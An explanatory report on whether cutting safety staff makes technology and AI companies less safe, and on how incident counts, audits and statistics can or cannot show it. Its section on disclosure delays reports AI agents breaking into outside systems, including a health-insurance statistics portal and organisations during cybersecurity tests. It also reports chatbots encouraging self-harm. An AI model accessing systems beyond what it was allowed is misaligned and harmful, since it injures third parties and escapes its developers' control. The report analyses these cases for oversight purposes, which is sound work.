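# Do Companies That Cut Safety Staff Become Less Safe, and How Can Outsiders Judge Safety Practice at Release?

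## What counts as safety staff, and what would "less safe" mean?

Safety staff are the people whose main work is to find, prevent or respond to harm from a company's products, whether they work for the company or for a contractor. Social media companies usually call this work "trust and safety". AI developers tend to spread it across several research and engineering teams. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes cuts to safety work at many large technology companies since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether products become more dangerous after such cuts, and about how outsiders could tell.

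The video platform TikTok is a typical case. In 2025 it put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk and planned to use AI more in moderation, which means deciding which posts break the rules and removing them. Unions and campaigners accused it of "sacrificing online safety" in an open letter (TUC, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*). TikTok told Parliament that its evidence pointed to faster and more effective moderation. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, answered that the company had "come up empty", and her committee noted that TikTok had shared neither its data nor its risk assessment (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation*, 2025).

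TikTok completed the cuts at the end of 2025. Three months later its policy director, Alistair Law, appeared before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the transcript, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), Law said that TikTok tests such changes for speed and efficacy before making them, and that it had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the British regulator. Daniel Zeichner, one of the MPs, cited a police report published that day on sex offenders who used virtual gifts in TikTok livestreams to reward children for performing acts on camera, and said a human being would have spotted that instantly.

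That may be true, but nobody at the hearing showed that the departed staff had watched livestreams, or that the abuse began after they left. The MPs also couldn't check TikTok's tests. A platform with 30 million British users will have some improving statistic and some scandal in any year, whatever its staffing, so both sides can claim that events have proved them right. Motyl and Ellingson (2024) wrote in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* that harmful content had "predictably" thrived after the layoffs of 2023. Some of their examples are increases, such as hate speech on X (formerly Twitter). They say others, such as Russian disinformation on Facebook, "continued", which is weak evidence that anything got worse.

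### Who does the work

The most familiar safety workers at a social platform are its moderators, who usually work in the operations department alongside the people who train them, check their decisions and run the response to a crisis. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, an industry body, describes the other functions in *Key Functions and Roles*. Policy staff write the rules. Engineers build the reporting tools and the models that detect forbidden posts, data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking content the platform carries, and investigators trace networks of abusers. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles.

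Cutting a hundred moderators can therefore slow content removal within days. If a company instead cuts a hundred data scientists, removal continues as before, but the company gradually loses track of what it misses.

Headcounts are also hard to interpret. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and write that most people in the profession are not moderators and that job titles vary between companies. But they are describing employees of platforms and service providers, and much front-line moderation happens at outside contractors in lower-wage countries, as Blackwell describes. A company can therefore keep its own payroll steady while ending a contract that covered most of the people reading posts. Blackwell cites an estimate of over 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, and Meta's own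 figure of 40,000 for its combined safety and security team.

Safety staff at an AI developer do several kinds of work. Evaluators test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Alignment researchers work on getting models to do what people intend, and on noticing when they don't. Safeguards engineers build the filters and monitoring that limit misuse once customers have the model, and security staff protect the model from theft. These jobs correspond fairly well to the risks that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Dealing with those social effects looks more like the daily work of a platform's trust and safety team.

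### How safety staff leave

A layoff eliminates jobs, usually to save money or change how the company works, while a dismissal removes a particular person for a stated reason. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" when it fired safety researchers, and the researchers say their dismissal will make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right, the dismissals will harm safety by discouraging the remaining staff from speaking up, and headcount figures would not show that harm.

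Workers who resign choose to leave, sometimes in protest. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. In such cases, bad conditions can cause the departures, and an observer who finds those conditions later may mistakenly blame the departures for them.

A company can reorganise its safety work without cutting any jobs. OpenAI reportedly disbanded a team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A month earlier, it had reportedly decided to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Changes like these can affect who has the authority to delay a release and whether that person is also responsible for releasing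 it.

Replacing staff with automation is the hardest change to judge from outside, because the company can claim that the work continues and has improved. Meta moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describe "skeleton teams" and tools that handle nuance poorly, especially outside English. These accounts could both be true, because an average dominated by widely spoken languages can improve while moderation in less common ones gets worse.

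Companies also choose how to describe staff losses. TikTok called a further round of trust and safety layoffs in July 2026 "a reorganisation", according to Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*. When half the founders of xAI, Musk's AI company, had left, Musk spoke of restructuring for speed, while former employees complained of missing safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

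### From staff to harm

A staff departure can lead to user harm through several steps. Staff carry out safety functions, such as testing a model before release or answering abuse reports. These functions keep safeguards (filters, reporting tools, limits on access) working. A weak safeguard can lead to harm only when people use the product. Exposure is the amount of use during which something could go wrong.

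A safety team's work can continue after the team is cut. Law told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some of the people TikTok cut had been labelling content for AI, a task that technical development had since overtaken, and that others had trained colleagues to interpret the platform's rules. If he is right, TikTok no longer needed anyone to do the labelling but still needed someone to do the training. LBC reported that, before the cuts, Onwurah had asked what the jobs at risk did for moderation, whether TikTok had assessed the danger to users, and whether outside providers would take over the work. A company can answer such questions before anyone is hurt.

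The later steps between staff cuts and harm don't necessarily follow from one another either. For example, a hypothetical company with a chatbot and ten safety staff lays off four of them in January. The remaining six give up conference talks but still run every test and reply to every user, so the company's safety functions are unchanged. In April they drop the monthly test of the filter that blocks advice on self-harm. The filter still works because nobody has changed the model. In July an update breaks the filter in Portuguese, and without the monthly test nobody finds out, but the company has no Portuguese-speaking customers yet, so nobody is exposed to the fault. In October it opens in Brazil, and thousands of people use the chatbot for ten weeks before someone asks for something the filter should have caught.

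Injury counts up to December would have made the layoff look harmless. An observer who arrived later would probably blame the layoff, although the company might have dropped the test even if it had kept all ten staff. Harm could also have risen with no further change in staff or safeguards if the Brazilian launch had brought in ten times as many users.

### Measures of harm, and of what comes before it

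"Less safe" might describe the functions, the safeguards or the harm, so the measures need separate names. An incident is an event in which a product caused harm or a safeguard failed in use. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which an analyst might count in user-days, posts or runs of an AI agent. People notice only some incidents, and the share they notice is the detection rate. The reporting rate is the share of noticed incidents that enters a public or official record. Hence:

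recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Suppose the invented chatbot has 2 million conversations a month in Portuguese and gives dangerous advice in 40 of them. People notice 10 of these incidents, and 2 reach a public database. Then the company lays off the staff who read complaints. Dangerous answers double to 80, but people notice only 8 and 1 reaches the database, so the public count falls by half even though the chatbot has become less safe.

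Prevalence, the share of a random sample of posts or model outputs that is harmful, avoids part of this problem because it can be measured without anyone complaining. But reviewers still have to recognise the harm, and a sample of ordinary size will miss rare disasters.

The difference between how much misinformation a platform carries and how much it finds came up when MPs held their March hearing. Onwurah asked the platforms whether they carried more misinformation than a year earlier. Meta's witness replied that the company had got better at finding it, and Onwurah objected that she had asked how much was there. TikTok (2026) answered by letter in April that it had removed about 2.8 million misinformation videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year before. It added that removals rise and fall for many reasons, including new tools, elections and wars. The increase could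 therefore reflect more misinformation, better detection or more videos overall.

Dividing removals by the number of videos published would help, but an outsider cannot do it with confidence. TikTok reported that violating videos made up 0.5 percent of all videos published. If that percentage refers to its 175 million removals, users published about 35 billion videos in the quarter. But Law had told the MPs that users uploaded 100 million videos a day, or about 9 billion a quarter. The quarter also ended just as the job cuts did, so its figures could show little of the cuts' effect in either direction. TikTok reported that 93 percent of the videos it removed had no views, up from 80 percent, but this figure excludes violating videos that it never caught.

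Leading indicators measure safety work or the condition of safeguards before harm occurs. Examples are how long abuse reports wait for an answer and how many languages the tests cover. In the invented company, the dropped test was visible in April, eight months before anyone was hurt. The weakness of these indicators is that staff can improve them without improving anything else, for example by closing abuse reports unread to reduce waiting times.

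### What outsiders can inspect

Much of the early evidence about an AI model's safety comes from its developer. A system card is a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call this a "model card", and Meta has used "system card" for its explanations of how algorithms work across its apps. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can compare the two documents to look for places where the developer departed from its own policy.

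Other evidence comes from outside the company. A third-party evaluation is a test of a model or safeguard by people who do not work for the company. An audit is an independent check of the company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and it can cover matters that model tests cannot, such as who approved a release and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues emphasise this difference. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally, so even rigorous tests of a single model cannot support a verdict on the whole organisation. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

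### Two questions

Whether cutting safety staff changes outcomes is a separate question from whether a developer's safety practice at release was sound. The second question concerns what the developer tested, fixed, decided and disclosed before and at the release of a particular model.

To find out whether cutting safety staff made a company less safe, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened at the same company over the same months without the cuts. The researcher also needs enough exposure for rare harms to appear, and a detection rate that stays the same after the cuts, even though the people who left may have been the ones detecting harms. Judging a release requires none of this. The assessor takes one model, one date and one standard, and checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. The assessor can find faults before anyone is harmed,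 without knowing how many staff the company has cut.

Outsiders can judge a company's safety practice only as far as they can see it. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about AI models rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An outsider may therefore be able to show that a promised test is missing, but not that a reported test was any good. Whether a release causes harm also depends partly on luck, so the outcome doesn't reliably show how careful the company was.

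Both questions came up at the March hearing. Allison Gardner, an MP, asked Wifredo Fernández of X about tools that people can use maliciously, and about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had been producing sexualised images of women. He referred her to the model cards and risk framework on xAI's website. "But it did not work though, did it?" she said. Fernández had pointed to documents and Gardner to an outcome, but neither addressed what xAI had tested before the release, what it had found, and what it had done about it.

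## What do incident counts measure, and what do they miss?

People who argue that a company has become more dangerous usually point to a count, such as more complaints, lawsuits or news stories this year than last. Such a count mixes exposure with three separate rates:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × detection rate × reporting rate

A cut to safety staff can raise the incident rate and lower the detection and reporting rates in the same month.

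Suppose a product harms people 100 times in a year. Staff and users notice 60 of these harms and report half of them, so 30 reach the public record. The company then cuts its safety staff. The next year the product causes 130 harms, but people notice only 40 percent of them, or 52. They again report half, so 26 reach the public record. Harm has risen by 30 percent, while reports have fallen by about 13 percent.

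A public incident count can fall while harm rises, even if detection drops only moderately. Suppose a company detects 60 percent of harmful incidents. If harm rises by 30 percent and the share of detected incidents that are reported stays the same, the count falls once detection drops below about 46 percent (60 divided by 1.3). The count can also rise when a company improves. If new reviewers raise detection from 60 to 90 percent and reduce harmful incidents from 100 to 80, and half of detected incidents are reported throughout, the public count goes up from 30 to 36.

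Analysts often try to avoid the problem by looking only at trends. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, consider trends more reliable than absolute numbers, because a stable bias affects the years being compared equally. If people always notice 60 percent of harms and report half of those, a 30 percent rise in harm produces a 30 percent rise in reports. Comparing trends is sensible for many questions, but it fails if a staff cut changes the share of harms that people notice.

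### Why better-run teams can look worse

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained medical investigators looked for errors that had harmed a patient or could have. They read patient charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about how their units worked, and 159 replied.

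The units whose staff rated their manager and colleagues more highly had more errors. The rank correlation between a unit's error rate and the quality of its nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness, and drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how well a unit was run. Both results suggest that the better-run units did not have more errors simply because their patients were sicker.

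Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and 0.31 (not statistically significant) for errors that they also found by reading charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

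With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson also wrote that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors", so she could not show that the open units were safer. Still, her results are a reason to be wary of ranking teams by their recorded errors. If the dismissals at OpenAI do discourage the remaining staff from speaking up, the company may record fewer problems.

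Researchers have found the same pattern in workplace injuries. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites work by Probst and colleagues on organisations with good and poor safety climates (roughly, how seriously staff think their employer takes safety). Where the climate was poor, 81 percent of eligible injuries went unreported, compared with 47 percent where it was good. At those rates, if two workplaces each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the one with the good climate 53, so the first would look nearly three times as safe.

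Between 2009 and 2012, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration checked employers' required injury logs and found violations at close to half of the sites it inspected. Workers told inspectors that they feared reprisals for reporting injuries. Fagan and Hodgson (2017), in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*, concluded that sites with lower reported injury rates were more likely to be leaving injuries out. The inspected sites may not be typical, but among them a low count was a reason to check the records more closely.

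### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from the record altogether, using a method called capture–recapture. To count fish, for example, ecologists mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. For incidents, researchers compare two separate lists and check how many incidents appear on both.

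Suppose one list has 40 incidents and another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list has caught 12 of the 40 incidents on the first, or 30 percent. If it catches those incidents no more readily than any others, it has caught 30 percent of all incidents. Its 30 entries then imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 more happened that appear on neither.

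Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, applied the method to injuries in 2013. One of their lists was the national injury register, to which employers must report. The other came from an insurer, to which workers report for themselves. The register had 70,063 injuries and the insurer 44,075, with 31,189 on both. The researchers estimated that another 13,522 injuries had reached neither list. (The plain formula, applied to the totals, gives about 16,000.)

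Some injuries were much more likely to go unreported than others. People in precarious jobs, which the researchers defined by insecure employment and inadequate income, left an estimated 22.6 percent of their injuries unreported, compared with 15 percent for people in secure jobs. Severity made a bigger difference. Of the injuries that put someone in hospital, 3.4 percent went unreported, compared with 18.1 percent of those for which the worker sought no care.

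So workers who keep their jobs after layoffs may report fewer incidents simply because they feel less secure, although Kreshpaj and colleagues compared different workers in a single year and did not follow any employer through a layoff. The figures on severity also suggest that outsiders can trust counts of serious incidents more than counts of minor ones, but serious incidents are usually too rare for a change in their number to mean much.

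There is some evidence that two-list estimates work. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compares two-list estimates of deaths at work in Norway with the deaths researchers found across four registers. The numbers agreed within the margin of error. But deaths are an easy case, because several authorities have their own reasons to record them.

The method works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other, which isn't true of lists drawn from the same newspapers. Suppose 100 incidents occur and the press covers 50 of them. Two databases collect incidents only from the press, and one includes 40 of the 50 while the other includes 30. They will have about 24 in common (40 × 30 / 50), so the formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. This is a good estimate of how many incidents the press covered, but it is only half the true total.

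The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be too small if one database covers mostly English-language news and another mostly Portuguese, or if analysts fail to notice that two entries describe the same event. A researcher who wants to know what happened after a staff cut would do better to pair a press-based list with one from a different kind of source, such as user complaints to a regulator.

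### The AI incident databases

There are a few large public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone, mostly news stories, and its editors group stories about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which clusters news reports and also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's entries by type of risk and broad cause. Because both use the same entries, a trend in the MIT tracker cannot confirm a trend in the AIID.

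Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of these, so any trend in the combined total is mostly a trend in clustered news stories. The researchers could match 1,901 of the incidents to companies' securities filings from before and after the event, and the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of those.

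Nearly everything else depends on somebody outside the company finding out and a journalist, lawyer or official writing about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents that involved children, notes that all three collections rely mainly on English-language sources. The collections include sudden and alarming events but usually miss a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, because it doesn't become news on any particular day.

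Press attention also changes over time, and not always because the danger has changed. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research that found news coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became rarer. For AI, changes in press attention could bias incident counts up or down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, warns that public excitement about AI raises the AIID's counts, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. A falling count in 2027 might only mean that journalists had stopped covering chatbot failures.

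The entries also vary enormously in how many instances of harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm in the United States, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase, but their estimate of the instances of harm in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries concerned individual people and three were reports of safety tests. The large numbers presumably come from the other three, which cover whole groups of users. One of those three relies on user numbers that OpenAI itself released, so part of the growth may come from a company's decision to publish a figure.

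None of the collections records exposure. To account for it, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. They attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 100 harms means between 50 and 200, so a rise to 130 after a staff cut could not be distinguished from uncertainty in the estimate. When the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no answer. This is honest, but it leaves many of the questions people ask about AI companies unanswered.

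The databases contain even less about causes. The MIT scheme can classify an incident by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. To connect an incident to a staff cut, an analyst would also need to know which test or filter failed and who used to maintain it, which journalists rarely know and companies rarely publish.

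Incident counts are hard to compare across companies because they depend on how many people use a product and how much reporters write about it. If a chatbot with 800 million users has 40 entries and a rival with 20 million users has 4, the larger company has ten times as many entries but only a quarter as many per user. The per-user rate still understates the rival's incidents, because reporters write less about products that few people have heard of.

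Incident counts also depend on which company is held responsible. The AIID lists the hackers in one case as deployers alongside Meta, whose system they exploited, so Allmendinger and colleagues reassigned responsibility based on the original articles, using two language models as coders. The models agreed well on which company had provided a system but less consistently on which had deployed it. Even when the right company is identified, each incident counts once, however serious it was. For example, two incidents count equally for Google's parent company, Alphabet: in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent.

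Uncertain dates also make it harder to compare the months before and after a layoff. For 865 of the 1,901 matched incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues had no start date and used the date under which the database listed the incident, so a harm that began before a layoff can be counted after it. Company counts work better for a narrow type of harm that has a complete source. Mengesha and colleagues give official filings on vehicle crashes as an example, but few harms from chatbots or AI agents have a comparable source.

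### Months between an incident and its disclosure

The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems help show how quickly serious incidents reach the public. The best documented case happened in Australia, where the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later.

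The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation. He said it would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model had accessed patient records.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, twelve weeks passed between the first access and the email. OpenAI took up to eight of those weeks to discover the breach and at least four more to tell the agency. In the formula, the first delay concerns detection and the second reporting, and both depended on people inside OpenAI. If nobody there had reviewed the old runs, the breach would probably still be unknown. The size of that review also shows how much the missing denominator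 matters, because one breach in billions of runs would look the same in an incident database as one in a few thousand.

Other developers also took months to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed a case from May. Victims sometimes notice first, as the model-sharing site Hugging Face did when OpenAI agents attacked it in July, but those that don't notice depend on the developer to disclose the breach.

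A count of publicly known incidents at the end of June 2026 would have included none of the Australian, Anthropic or Google cases, although all of them had begun by then. Because incidents can take months to become public, the latest quarter in any such count will tend to look safer than it was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a correction that epidemiologists call nowcasting. If past experience suggests that only 25% of incidents become public within three months, 5 known incidents from the last three months imply a total of about 20. The correction assumes that these delays don't change. If a company lays off the people who review old logs, delays will probably lengthen, and the corrected number will also be too low.

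Some of the delay is company policy. On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that did not include the Australian case. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", for security reasons. There is a good argument for giving a victim time to fix a weakness before criminals hear of it. But incidents that affect outsiders may then be published later than the company's internal ones, so someone who read only the first six reports would have thought the problem milder than it was.

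### What companies must report, and who gets to see it

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. As of January 2026, the institute could name only two developers publicly known to be covered, OpenAI and xAI.

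The law also covers only a few kinds of event. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. If an AI agent breaks into a government statistics portal and injures nobody, the incident fits none of the categories the law firm lists.

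The public will see very little of what companies do report. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A reader of the yearly report may learn that the state reviewed, say, seven incidents, but not whether five of them came from a company that had just cut its safety staff.

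Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had that month postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so for now the duty on general-purpose models matters more.

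New York's RAISE Act will add a reporting duty in 2027 that is about as narrow as California's and also does not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such. Australia was not on their list of jurisdictions with such a requirement when the OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. Its government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

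US securities law requires listed companies to publicly disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before or after each of their 1,901 matched incidents. In half of the cases, the companies had not disclosed it at either time. They had disclosed the relevant risk type for 67 percent of system failures, a category that includes errors and attacks on the system, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. If a platform cut its election misinformation team, its filings would probably contain little about what happened to elections afterwards.

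## What would it take to show that a staff cut caused harm?

Even with a complete record of incidents, a researcher would need two things to blame a staff cut: enough incidents to tell a real change from chance, and a believable estimate of how many would have happened if the company had kept its staff.

### What a clean record proves

If an AI developer cuts its safety staff and then makes 20 releases without a serious incident, that is weak evidence that the cut did no harm.

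If each release has the same probability p of causing an incident, independently of the others, then the chance that n releases in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

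Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 releases it gives 15 percent (the exact answer is 14 percent). A developer with no serious incidents in 20 releases could therefore still have about a one-in-seven risk of one at each release.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery. It used published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a surgical injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

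A company with 60 clean releases has a bound of 5 percent, but it may be no safer than the company with 20, because the bound is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting with what people already know about the risk and updating that with the clean record, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For an AI release, that knowledge could include test results and near misses.

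The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident. If people notice only half of incidents, the bound for 20 clean releases rises to about 28 percent. And 20 small updates are weak evidence about the risk of a much more capable model, because p won't be the same.

### How many incidents it takes to detect a doubling

Now suppose that incidents do happen, and a researcher compares two periods with equal exposure, one before the cut and one after. Let R be the incident rate after the cut divided by the rate before. *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a reference sheet for planning medical field trials, gives a formula that works out as follows:

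incidents needed before the cut = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate: if nothing has changed, the test will report a change in either direction 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real change of size R four times out of five. For a doubling, R = 2:

2.8² × 3 / 1² = 23.5

The researcher needs about 23.5 incidents before the cut and twice as many after it, or about 70 in total.

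If the rate hasn't changed, each of the 70 incidents is equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss, so about 35 should fall after the cut. Chance alone would put 44 or more there only about one time in fifty. If the rate has doubled, each incident has a two in three chance of falling after the cut, so the researcher would expect about 47 there and would see at least 44 about four times in five.

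Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. By the same formula, it takes about 280 incidents to detect a 40 percent rise and 950 to detect a 20 percent rise. A product with hundreds of millions of users could become 20 percent more dangerous, which would hurt a lot of people, and almost no public record would contain enough incidents to show it.

The formula counts only recorded incidents. If the true rate doubles while the detection rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, the recorded rate rises by only a third, and the researcher needs about 385 recorded incidents instead of 70. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but thirty incidents from one broken filter are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

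### Comparing before with after

The simplest design compares a company with itself before and after the cut. Researchers often use a more careful version, the interrupted time series. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* describes how they fit a trend to the months before the change and extend it into the months afterwards. The extended line estimates what would have happened without the change.

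This assumes that nothing else changed the trend at the same time. *The Free Caesareans Policy in Low-Income Settings*, which used the method in Mali, lists three main dangers: a change in the population, a change in how researchers measure the outcome, and other events that affect it. All three can accompany a staff cut if users leave, the people who label harmful posts lose their jobs, and a new owner rewrites the rules.

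Facebook's experience in 2020 shows how hard such a series is to interpret. The company sent its content reviewers home in March because of the pandemic and relied more on automation (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). Review capacity therefore fell suddenly, for reasons unrelated to money trouble or a new owner. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second, a fall of 46 percent.

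Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers, and it was probably right. But the figure had already fallen by two thirds between the last quarter of 2019, when it was 5 million, and the first quarter of 2020, when the reviewers were away for a month at most. A researcher who extended that trend might conclude that losing the reviewers made no difference. The pandemic also changed how much time people spent online and how distressed they were.

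Prevalence would have been a better measure than a count of content acted on, but the same shortage made it harder to calculate. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) acknowledge that reduced review capacity affected the company's ability to measure prevalence in some areas that quarter. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook could not calculate it at all for violent and graphic content.

People can mistake an existing trend for the effect of a change. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes national hospital safety programmes that evaluators credited with lowering death rates, although other downward trends explained the improvement. Hospitals around the world had adopted the programmes by the time better studies corrected the mistake. A critic of layoffs could similarly blame them for harm that was already rising.

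### Comparing the company with others

A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change at a company that kept its staff from the change at one that cut them. Suppose harmful posts rise from 10 to 15 per 10,000 views at the platform that cut staff, and from 2 to 4 at a rival that didn't. The estimated effect of the cut is 5 minus 2, or 3 more harmful posts per 10,000 views.

The subtraction is valid only if harm at the two platforms would have changed in parallel without the cut. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that whether changes are parallel depends on the scale. In the example, harm doubled at the rival. If harm at the platform that cut staff would also have doubled without the cut, it would have reached 20 instead of 15, and the researcher should conclude that the cut reduced harm. The researcher has to choose whether to assume equal absolute changes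 or equal proportional changes before seeing the data, and defend the choice.

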